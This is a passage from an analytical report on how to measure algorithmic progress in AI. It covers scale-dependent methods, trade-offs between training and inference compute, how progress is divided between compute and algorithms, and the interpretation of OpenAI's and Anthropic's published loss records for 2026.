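| FlashAttention (less movement of data in memory) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (stores less data per token) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token uses only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The methods in the last two rows improved with size, as Sanderson and colleagues predicted, although their reported gains never exceeded 1. But the supposedly independent methods lost about half of their combined gain when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, they would provide no gain at about 220 million parameters. That is hard to believe, because developers use layer normalisation and rotary encoding, or close variants of them, in much larger models. The short training runs may partly explain this result,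 since full training of the standard nanoGPT model takes about 600,000 steps.

The reported losses also do not match two of the gains. In the larger model, multi-query attention and sparse attention reached losses of 3.535 and 3.418, both below the unmodified model's 3.542, so their gains should be above 1 by the study's own definition. For these two methods, the experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. Two model sizes so close together also provide little evidence about a model a thousand times larger.

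Sanderson and colleagues also estimated gains from published results. The estimates were 20 to 50 for the transformer, 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, and about 1.7 each for layer normalisation and rotary encoding. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an account of the same study, Josephson (2025) attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain to compute-dependent methods.

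Josephson concludes that developers need a lot of compute to find such methods, because the methods would look unpromising in small tests. He also reports an objection from Tom Davidson of Forethought, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress has not slowed even though fewer groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which could be enough to show that a method improves with scale. On either view, researchers should test a new method at several compute budgets and look at the trend before rejecting it.

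### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 10^23 extrapolates by more than six orders of magnitude. At that range, a small error in the exponent produces a large error in the estimated gain. Starting from a 26-fold gain at 3 × 10^16, an exponent of 0.3 gives a gain of about 2,400-fold at 10^23, and an exponent of 0.5 gives about 47,000-fold. Epoch AI adds that the degree of scale dependence may itself change with scale, in which case no single exponent would fit the whole range.

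The fitted exponents also depend on the irreducible loss. Gundlach and colleagues set it at 1.9, while the studies they cite found values from 1.68 to 2.01 on similar text. They also used only one-layer LSTMs, which worked best at the sizes they tested. Much larger LSTMs might do better with more layers, and the transformer's advantage would then be smaller than extrapolated.

Translation results from 2017 allow a partial check of the extrapolation from Gundlach and colleagues' curves. In the original tests, the smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 operations and matched or beat a rival that took 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of at least 23-fold. The larger transformer needed about a fiftieth of the compute of another rival. The curves imply a 91-fold gain at the compute of 2017, or 77-fold in the revised version. The extrapolation seems somewhat too high, but it is of the right order of magnitude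 at about 100 times the compute of the experiments behind the curves. The comparison is loose because the task was different and at least one of the rivals was not an LSTM.

The experiments also leave out changes in data, which could make the slope of a scaling law steeper or shallower. Patel and Han suggest that careful selection of text helps small models most. Forethought cites a study that supports this, which found that filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is better not to filter at all.

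For post-training, the evidence is mostly indirect. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so a model that almost never succeeds can't learn much from it. Forethought therefore thinks these methods probably become more valuable with scale, but knows of no study that measures their gain as a function of compute. Such a study would be hard to design because post-training follows several other stages that also affect the result.

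Epoch AI pointed out in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. An improvement whose value rises only with compute cannot explain those gains, and Epoch AI considers better data a more likely cause.

The 91% share could nevertheless be too low. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of 2, but two papers that Forethought cites found gains of 7 at 10^22 operations and 20 at 10^20, and in both the gain kept growing with compute. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post that introduced the study, gives one reason for the low figure of 2. Mixture-of-experts models need more training tokens per active parameter than ordinary transformers, so comparisons that give both the same amount understate the gain. The commenter reads a 2025 paper as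 showing that, when each gets the right amount, the gain is threefold if the model uses one eighth of its experts at a time and sixfold if it uses one thirty-second.

Even accurate measurements may be a poor guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers developed methods suited to large training runs because they expected runs to get larger. With a fixed compute budget, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. The historical record cannot be used to test this, because training compute was growing throughout. It also contains only two large scale-dependent changes, too few to estimate how often another might occur.

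### Comparing with last year's methods

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that scale dependence probably has only a small effect on the rates of software progress that AI companies calculate for themselves. He accepts that growing compute inflates measured software progress, which matters for whether that progress could accelerate on its own. But he thinks companies most likely compare their new methods with the previous year's, so their calculations don't include the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs.

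He illustrates the remaining bias with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It estimates from its scaling curves that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3. Part of that gain may exist only because the company tripled its compute.

Davidson's correction is to hold compute at the earlier year's level:

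1. Train a model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 operations, the 2025 budget.
2. Use the 2025 scaling curve to estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. In his example, this is 2.5 × 10^25.
3. Divide the second figure by the first. The corrected gain is 2.5.

The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 is modest because the gain in this example grows only as about C^0.26. If a year's new methods were as scale-dependent as the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which has an exponent of 0.42, tripling compute would inflate the measured gain 1.6-fold, and a 4.3-fold increase would inflate it 1.8-fold. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on most years bringing no change as scale-dependent as the transformer. This is consistent with the small, steady gains that Gundlach and colleagues found for most of the newer methods they tested.

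Changing the baseline every year also prevents old improvements from being counted again. With a fixed LSTM baseline and an exponent of 0.42, if compute grew 4.3-fold a year for eight years, the measured gain would grow by a factor of about 130 without any new invention.

Davidson is guessing at how companies make these calculations, and he asks them to publish the figures he needs for his correction. Outside researchers can rarely produce these figures, because they would have to know a company's current methods and repeat a training run on the scale of its largest model from the year before.

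## Including the computation used when a model runs

The estimates so far treat performance as the result of algorithm quality and training compute. A developer can also spend computation each time a model works on a question, as the chess engines did when they examined more positions before a move. A language model can write out longer reasoning, or produce many answers and keep the best one. Run-time computation is therefore a third input to the trade-off, and the combinations that give equal performance form a surface instead of a curve. Leaving it out of an estimate makes its contribution look like the effect of better algorithms or more training compute.

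### The exchange rate in a board game

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provides the cleanest measurement, using the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. A larger board makes the game harder in a regular way. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, which gives the rating scale a fixed upper limit.

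Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself and searches possible continuations before each move. During training, every network searched 64 positions per move. Jones then took networks from different stages of training on the 9 × 9 board and had them search between 1 and 512 positions per move.

At equal playing strength, a network with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the run-time computation. The relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with run-time computation proportional to C^(−1.18), where C is training compute. The line ends when the search is down to a single position and run-time computation can't be reduced further. Jones was surprised that training and run-time computation replaced each other so easily. His explanation is that a search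 only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position the network might meet.

Hex is a simple game with a maximum level of play, and the rate at which training computation can replace run-time computation changes near that maximum. In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated and extended the experiment. Among weak players, cutting training computation tenfold required about 40 times the run-time computation. Among strong players, using 40 times the training computation cut run-time computation only by a factor of about 13. At perfect play the trade-off disappeared, because larger networks could not play perfectly without some search.

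### Exchange rates for other tasks

Villalobos and Atkinson also surveyed techniques from before reasoning models. The table shows the largest range over which each technique lets a developer trade one kind of computation for the other.

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in run-time computation |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Tree search in Hex | 40-fold | 40-fold |
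| Pruning (removing parameters after training) | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Many attempts, only a few of which can be checked | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Many attempts, all checked cheaply | about 1,000-fold | about 1,000,000-fold |

The last row is the least certain because it extends a curve fitted to one code-writing system over twice the range of the data, and results on mathematics problems levelled off instead. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that combining techniques would usually save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, since many of them work in the same way.

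Whether it is worthwhile to trade training computation for run-time computation depends on how often people will use the model, because training happens once but every answer requires run-time computation. As a rule of thumb, the number of operations needed to produce one token is about the square root of the number used in training. A model trained with 10^24 operations would then need 10^12 per token, or 10^15 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If Jones's rate applied, the developer could use a tenth as much computation for training and 15 times as much for each answer. This would reduce total computation only if the model gave fewer than about 64 million answers. With 300 million users asking one question a day, it would reach that number in about five hours.

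Developers of popular models therefore have a reason to go the other way and train small models for longer. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how far, by adding the number of attempts, k, to the usual scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L measures how often all k attempts at a task fail. The k attempts take 2Nk operations per token, so a model with half the parameters can make twice as many attempts with the same computation. When run-time computation was included, the best model was much smaller than the usual rule of 20 training tokens per parameter implies. Roberts and colleagues confirmed this by training such models, though all had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were easy.

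### How much reasoning models gained

OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, appeared in late 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o, its likely base, using the scores of OpenAI's GPT models as the reference curve. The estimated gain was about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave gains between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. They think the reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20.

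*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) measures the exchange rate between training and inference computation for newer models by comparing the best models at different levels of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, those trained with about 10^24 operations used 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with about 10^25 used 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is close to Jones's factor of 15.

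Tokens are an imperfect unit here because larger models use more computation per token. By the square-root rule, a model trained with ten times the compute uses about 3.2 times as much computation per token, so the 14-fold difference in tokens is only about a 4.5-fold difference in operations. Most of the training figures are also third-party estimates, and the models' developers use different methods.

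Reinforcement learning may substitute for run-time computation at a much worse rate than pretraining does. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in run-time computation raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At half the slope, matching the first gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers the evidence thin, because the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. Better training methods can also change the slope, which more than doubled from one method to another in one study.

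### A better method or more computation?

Reasoning training raises a model's score even when the number of tokens stays the same, as a better algorithm would. It also teaches the model to make good use of much longer reasoning, so using more computation can raise the score further. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to each effect. On a logarithmic scale, that would divide a tenfold gain into two factors of about 3.2.

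In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord attributes a larger share of the gains to computation used when a model runs. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, he finds that reasoning training added 6 percentage points when the model used the same number of tokens. Letting it reason for up to 30 times as long added another 28 points.

The split depends on which change an analyst counts first. Suppose the old model would have gained only 1 point from using 30 times as many tokens, because it could not keep a long argument coherent. An analyst who counts the training first attributes 6 of the 34 points to the training and 28 to the extra tokens. An analyst who counts the tokens first attributes 1 point to them and 33 to the training. Both calculations are correct, because most of the gain requires both changes.

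*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reasoning training among the changes that a measure of efficiency does not really capture. This is too strong for a single benchmark, where a small model with reasoning training can match a larger one without it, and the ratio of their training compute is a meaningful measure of the gain. But that ratio applies only to a specific amount of run-time computation, and most gains are published without that amount.

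### The falling cost of a fixed score

The price of reaching a given score provides another measure of progress. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price that any provider charged. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and fitted

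log(price) = constant + b × log-odds of the score + c × date

The coefficient c gives the annual change in price at a fixed score. Two adjustments are meant to separate better algorithms from the other causes of this change. The first is to use only the price trend for open-weight models. Anyone can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. The second is to divide that trend by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware.

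| Annual fall in price | GPQA Diamond | AIME-style mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open-weight models, after the hardware adjustment | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The hardware adjustment may be slightly too large. Its source reports that performance per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.30 a year, which would leave about 3.5-fold and 3.6-fold. The choice of models matters more. Among all open-weight models, including those that were never the best value, the price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the hardware adjustment alone. The gap between the first two rows could reflect better methods at closed developers as well as competition.

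Some of the threefold fall may come from heavier spending on training, because a developer can lower the price of reaching a given score by distilling a large model or training a small one for longer. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that makes the best use of their training compute. That alone would make each token about 1.7 times cheaper each year, though some of the shrinkage comes from mixture-of-experts designs, which are an algorithmic improvement.

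Newer models can also need fewer tokens to reach the same score. Epoch AI reports that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model's price per token was higher, so the cost fell less, by about threefold in eight months, or a rate of about fivefold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Part of the progress in benchmark scores came from this extra spending. Among the best-value models, the log-odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 with the price held fixed. On the mathematics test, the figures were 2.6 and 2.2.

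### A forecast that leaves out run-time spending

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much the run-time budget affects performance on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models, when they can use 2.5 million tokens per task, have a time horizon of about two hours at an 80% success rate. AISI had earlier found that the horizon at that budget doubled every 4.7 months.

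A forecast that extends the trend in task length can be too late if it assumes that progress comes only from training. Going from 2-hour to 14-hour tasks takes 2.8 doublings, which would take 13 months on the trend. But AISI found that the same generation of models already had a horizon of about 14 hours with 50 million tokens per task, so the forecast is 13 months too late for anyone willing to pay for 20 times as many tokens.

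If effective compute grows about thirteenfold a year, as in the example at the start of this report, it grows about 17-fold in 13 months. On this test, the larger token budget improved the result as much as that growth in training did. A forecaster can also make the opposite error. If they use the 14-hour result to predict what a company will get from 2.5 million tokens per task, their forecast will be 13 months too early.

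Newer models gain more from a larger token budget, so forecasts need to correct the slope of the trend as well as its starting point. For models from the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Applied to the 4.7-month doubling time, that difference would shorten it to 2.9 months. The budget mattered less for older models, many of which levelled off quickly whatever their budget, according to AISI. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability as a curve over run-time computation and comparing generations of models over the same range.

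### When run-time computation stops substituting

Extra attempts at a problem help only if there is a way to pick out a good one. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. If the attempts are programs, a programmer can run all 300 against a set of tests and keep one that passes. Without a test, picking an answer at random still succeeds only 1% of the time, and a majority vote helps only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one.

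Longer reasoning has a similar limit. AISI found the largest gains in areas such as code, cybersecurity and mathematics, where a model can check its work and recover from mistakes. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. More reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned, and in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that covers several kinds of thinking, raising the reasoning budget from medium to high helped about twice as much on logical reasoning as on world knowledge.

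Run-time spending becomes a limited resource only when it grows faster than the cost of the human work it replaces. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer tasks take more computation for the same reason they take people more time. If a task twice as long costs twice as much, the model's cost relative to a person's is unchanged, and the developer could repeat the gain. This accounts for some of the effect in AISI's data, because a small budget can stop a model partway through a long task.

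*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, an analysis of METR's data, suggests that AI agents have mostly not become more expensive relative to human workers so far. Successful runs on tasks near each model's 50% time horizon cost about 3% as much as human work, with no upward trend. Limiting spending to 1/32 of the human cost barely changed the time horizon's doubling time of about three months. Ord had argued that the best agents may be getting less competitive with people on cost. His method overstates the hourly cost because it divides the budget needed for the longest successful tasks by a shorter typical task length. For GPT-5, it implies a budget of more than $10 for tasks of one to two hours, while the median successful run cost $1.29. The 3% figure may be too low, since it leaves out failed runs and models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks.

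If a model costs 3% as much as a person, spending on it could rise about 33-fold before the two cost the same. Redwood Research suggests that, for work that is easy to check, doubling the time horizon through run-time computation alone might take eight times as much computation. A person would cost twice as much for tasks twice as long, so each doubling would raise the model's relative cost fourfold, from 3% to 12%, then 48%, then 192%. The third doubling would make sense only for work that people could not do or could not finish in time.

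## Dividing past progress between computation and algorithms

Forecasters often want to know how much of a steady rise in AI capability came from larger training runs. If computation accounted for 60% of past progress, freezing training compute would seem to leave progress at 40% of its old pace.

Under the a × C form, the logarithms of the two growth rates add up, so each input's share of progress is its logarithm divided by the total. With training compute growing 4.3-fold a year and software progress of threefold, computation's share is log 4.3 / log 12.9, or 57%. With tenfold software progress, it is 39%. The order in which an analyst counts the two inputs doesn't change these shares, but it does when a method's gain depends on scale.

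### One change, two shares

In Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and transformers, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computation to match a transformer using 10^15 operations, and 26 times as much to match one using 3 × 10^16. Suppose a developer moves from an LSTM at the smaller budget to a transformer at the larger one. An LSTM would need 26 × 3 × 10^16, or 7.8 × 10^17, operations to match the final model. Measured in LSTM computation, the developer's total progress is therefore 780-fold, or 2.89 orders of magnitude.

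| Order of credit | First step | Second step | Computation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation first | 30-fold, from computation | 26-fold, from the transformer | 51% |
| Algorithm first | 6.3-fold, from the transformer | 124-fold, from computation | 72% |

In the second row, a 30-fold increase in computation counts as a 124-fold advance because the developer uses it on a transformer, whose advantage grows as computation increases.

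Scaling up the LSTM alone would have given a 30-fold advance, and switching to the transformer alone a 6.3-fold one. Those multiply to 189. The remaining factor of 4.1, which is 21% of the progress measured in orders of magnitude, required both changes. The two rows differ only in whether they attribute this factor to computation or to algorithms.

The split also depends on the unit used to measure progress. With the revised study's LSTM exponent of 0.067, computation accounts for 57% to 68% of the fall in reducible loss.

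The same problem is more extreme in chess. Christiano used hippke's measurements to compare Fritz, the computer chess champion of 1995, with Stockfish 8. Modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of the winner's computation by far more than a thousandfold. Hardware therefore looks more important for reaching the 1995 level. Software looks more important for reaching the 2015 level, because the old program gains so little from extra computation that it could hardly get there.

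### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing winnings among cooperating players, is a standard way to get a single answer:

1. List every order in which the inputs could arrive.
2. In each order, record how much progress each input adds when it arrives.
3. Average each input's contributions over all the orders.

In the example, computation adds 1.48 orders of magnitude when it comes first and 2.09 when it comes second. The average is 1.79, or 62% of the total, and the transformer accounts for the other 38%. Three inputs would have six possible orderings, and four would have 24.

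The shares always add up to 100%, and the order in which the inputs are listed doesn't affect them. But the method splits the joint 21% equally, so a reader who sees only "62%" can't tell that a fifth of the progress needed both inputs. The shares also depend on how the analyst groups the inputs. If some gain needs more computation, a new architecture and better data all at once, computation gets half of it when architecture and data count as one input called "algorithms", and a third when they count separately.

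The choice of period affects these shares even more. If the LSTM and transformer curves continue to 10^23 operations, a very long extrapolation, computation's average share rises to 80%, with a range from 66% to 93%. The transformer's share falls from 38% to 20%, even though its advantage over the LSTM grows from 26-fold to about 14,000-fold.

An average also doesn't describe what would have happened in any particular scenario. If training compute had stayed at 10^15 operations, the developer would still have gained the transformer's 6.3-fold advance, which is 28% of the total rather than the average of 38%. Anyone estimating how much progress a freeze on computation would have prevented should use the order that counts the algorithm first, and report the average only as a summary.

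### Whether hardware leads software

All these calculations treat advances in computation and algorithms as separate. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI forecasting, argued soon after Christiano offered his chess prize that much software progress results from hardware progress. Over the history of AI, computation grew by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour applied to the field grew by only a few. Cheaper computation improved performance directly, and it also let researchers run more experiments, tune chess programs more finely and adopt methods that work well only at large scale. On this view, much software work adapts methods to newly affordable hardware.

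Shulman accepted that looking at trends can't separate the effects of two inputs that rise together. He relied on tests of old and new programs on old and new machines, and on shocks to the supply of computation. These shocks included the arrival of graphics chips that could do general computing and the end of Dennard scaling, the period when smaller transistors allowed faster chips without extra power per unit of area.

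One way to make the argument precise is to assume that each method has a range of compute budgets over which more computation helps. Returns diminish beyond that range, and a new method helps mainly by extending it. The transformer fits this description fairly well, since its advantage was modest at small budgets. So do the improvements that Patel and Han regard as removing obstacles to larger runs, such as mixture-of-experts designs, better placement of the normalisation step and FlashAttention.

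The comparison with labour is the weakest step. Researchers' work determines how fast algorithms improve, not how good they are. A workforce that never grew could still improve its methods every year, so slow growth in labour does not show that algorithms contributed little. Some old methods also could not have caught up on any plausible hardware. For example, no affordable computer would have made Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that worked from hand-written rules, a match for GPT-3. hippke's comparison of two Stockfish versions also showed little sign of adaptation to bigger machines.

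The delay between hardware becoming affordable and someone finding the method that uses it well matters most for forecasting. If the delay is short and regular, a forecaster can extend the hardware trend and assume that algorithms will follow. If it varies by a decade, the date being forecast depends on discoveries that the hardware trend does not predict.

### The case that algorithms now dominate

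Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That is at most about a ninth of the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra. Kaplan added that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research.

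Kaplan's position and Shulman's are compatible because they count different computation. Kaplan's claim is about the training runs that produce models. Shulman also credits hardware for the methods that research computation helps to find. If a company doubles its spending on experiments and finds a way to halve the computation its training run needs, Kaplan would attribute the gain to algorithms, while Shulman would attribute at least part of it to hardware.

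Under the a × C form, algorithms account for most of the progress whenever software progress is faster than the growth in training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that software progress is about fourfold a year. If training compute grows 4.3-fold a year, algorithms' share is 49%. The claim that algorithms dominate therefore holds only if software progress has sped up or the relevant training runs have grown more slowly than the industry's.

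Attributing a larger share of progress to software can imply very high rates of software progress. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to something other than larger training runs and more spending on data. If training compute grew 4.3-fold a year and software supplied all the rest, a 60% share would mean ninefold annual software progress, and 80% would mean about 340-fold. But if compute for the best models only tripled in two and a half years, close to the upper limit that Epoch AI observed for most of them up to September 2025, the same shares would mean 1.9-fold and 5.8-fold a year. A share is therefore hard to judge without knowing how fast computation grew, and Kaplan's limit of 10^26 operations gives only the size of recent runs.

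### The companies' own loss records

OpenAI and Anthropic have since published records that address the question more directly. OpenAI's covers 13 base models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain used this record, leaving out an unreleased internal model, to fit their slopes of 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year after. At the later slope, progress that previously took a year takes about seven weeks.

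The ratio of the two slopes is 7.1, but it depends on the fit. METR, where Cotra and Denain did the analysis, gives a range of about four to ten, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

Progress has been uneven across individual models. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also scored about the same. Whether matching GPT-4.5 was an advance in software depends on how much computation GPT-5.5 used.

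The slopes are easier to interpret when converted into effective compute. The table starts from a loss of 0.90, close to GPT-4o's, and assumes a scaling exponent γ of 0.15. The irreducible loss is unknown, so the table shows three possible values.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Annual growth at the old slope | Annual growth at the new slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 7.4-fold |
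| 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 27-fold |

Threefold software progress would give a rate of thirteenfold a year. The rate since February 2026 could be above or below that, but the earlier rate is far below it in every row. The flat years before 2026 therefore need explaining at least as much as the steep fall that followed. A smaller exponent would raise all the figures.

Anthropic's record, which Kaplan published in reply, shows a steadier decline in loss. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

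oaoage notes that only the slopes can be compared, not the levels, because each company tested its models on its own code. Even the slopes are only roughly comparable, since the same improvement in a model can reduce loss more on text that is harder to predict. Anthropic's record also has flat stretches. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's version of the ECI.

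### Explanations for the faster fall

Researchers may have begun to find better pretraining methods and data more quickly, possibly with help from AI. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. If discovery has already sped up, the steep slope could last or become steeper.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, criticises METR for leaving out an explanation that fits public information, a delayed scale-up at OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart, and OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research all at once, and then used the computation it had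 accumulated for several larger runs in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 are long enough for this, since outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. gw calls this account the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, without insisting that it is true.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports in late 2024 that companies no longer saw enough return from scaling pretraining, and the widespread disappointment with GPT-4.5 the following February. GPT-4.5's low loss shows that OpenAI could already improve on GPT-4o's base model with a larger run. OpenAI then went back to base models with higher losses, so part of the flat stretch reflects which models it chose to build. Larsen and colleagues describe the same mechanism when they warn that, under limits on pretraining, companies would keep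 discovering methods they could not use, and a company that later broke the limit could catch up very quickly.

Saved software progress could also be large enough to produce the new slope. Eight months at that slope lowers the loss by about 0.10, which requires 2.3 to 7.4 times the effective compute under the table's assumptions. Two years of saved software progress at threefold a year would supply a factor of nine without any increase in training compute. If the exponent were 0.10 instead of 0.15, the requirement would be 3.4 to 20 times, and larger runs might have to supply some of it.

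A growing share of code in the training data may have exaggerated the fall in loss on OpenAI's code. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord is concerned the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges its held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact. The change of tokenizer at GPT-4o came too early to cause a bend in 2026. But if OpenAI did not correct for the change, and the newer tokenizer packs more characters into each token, the change would have raised the loss per token and hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the later acceleration look sharper than it was.

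Anthropic's faster decline on a different body of code is some evidence that a quirk of OpenAI's sample doesn't explain OpenAI's result, but it isn't evidence against a general shift towards training on code. Ivanov's results were nearly the same for code and web pages, which makes a large distortion less likely, but he studied open-weight models.

The delayed scale-up seems the best starting point, because it explains both the flat years and the steep ones, and the bend is clearest at the company that had the trouble. Discovery may also have sped up. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a backlog of research eventually runs out, while a higher rate of discovery could continue.

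*nostalgebraist's Shortform* breaks down the trend in ECI capability scores by company and finds that each company sped up once: OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. It suggests that the later change may simply be large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic a year or so after OpenAI. If so, a forecaster who treated the 2025 change as a new acceleration of the whole field would be counting one improvement twice.

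### Why capability scores did not bend with the loss

If base models really began to improve several times faster in early 2026, benchmark scores might be expected to rise faster too, but the ECI and METR's own capability index show no change in trend at that point. In a research note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest this is because models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Progress in using tokens can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. The balance between these two kinds of progress has shifted over time at OpenAI, and models can use output tokens flexibly in both indices.

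On that account, the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 improved mainly by using more tokens well, while better base models account for more of the improvement in 2026. The combined score could rise steadily through both periods. Consistent with this, Epoch AI found that reasoning models' scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models on the three measures that sped up. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, so they have less opportunity to benefit from working longer. However, Epoch AI warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

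METR's explanation is a hypothesis, published in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. It also depends on a coincidence, in which gains from using tokens slowed at about the time that gains from pretraining sped up, and by a similar amount. Researchers could test the explanation by giving successive models the same small allowance of output tokens. If it is right, scores should rise slowly across models released before 2026 and faster across later ones.

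### Data that would separate the explanations

Training compute for each of the 13 models would help most in dividing the progress. Raschka asks for OpenAI's chart with training operations instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If the old and new models fell on a single curve, larger runs would explain the whole decline. Any leftward shift of the newer models would be software progress. For example, if the loss has a floor of 0.3 and an exponent of 0.15, lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 takes 3.4 times the effective compute. Software would have contributed nothing to that decline if OpenAI had used 3.4 times as many operations, and all of it if the number of operations had stayed the same.

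Rerunning old recipes would answer the question without relying on an assumed curve. A developer already has the old recipe at the old budget and the new recipe at the new budget. Two more runs complete the square:

- The new recipe at the old budget shows what the algorithm contributes when it gets credit first. It costs no more than the old model did.
- The old recipe at the new budget shows what computation contributes when it gets credit first. It costs as much as a second flagship model, so a developer would probably train several smaller versions and extrapolate.

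Together they give both shares, and the gap between the shares shows how much of the progress needed both inputs.

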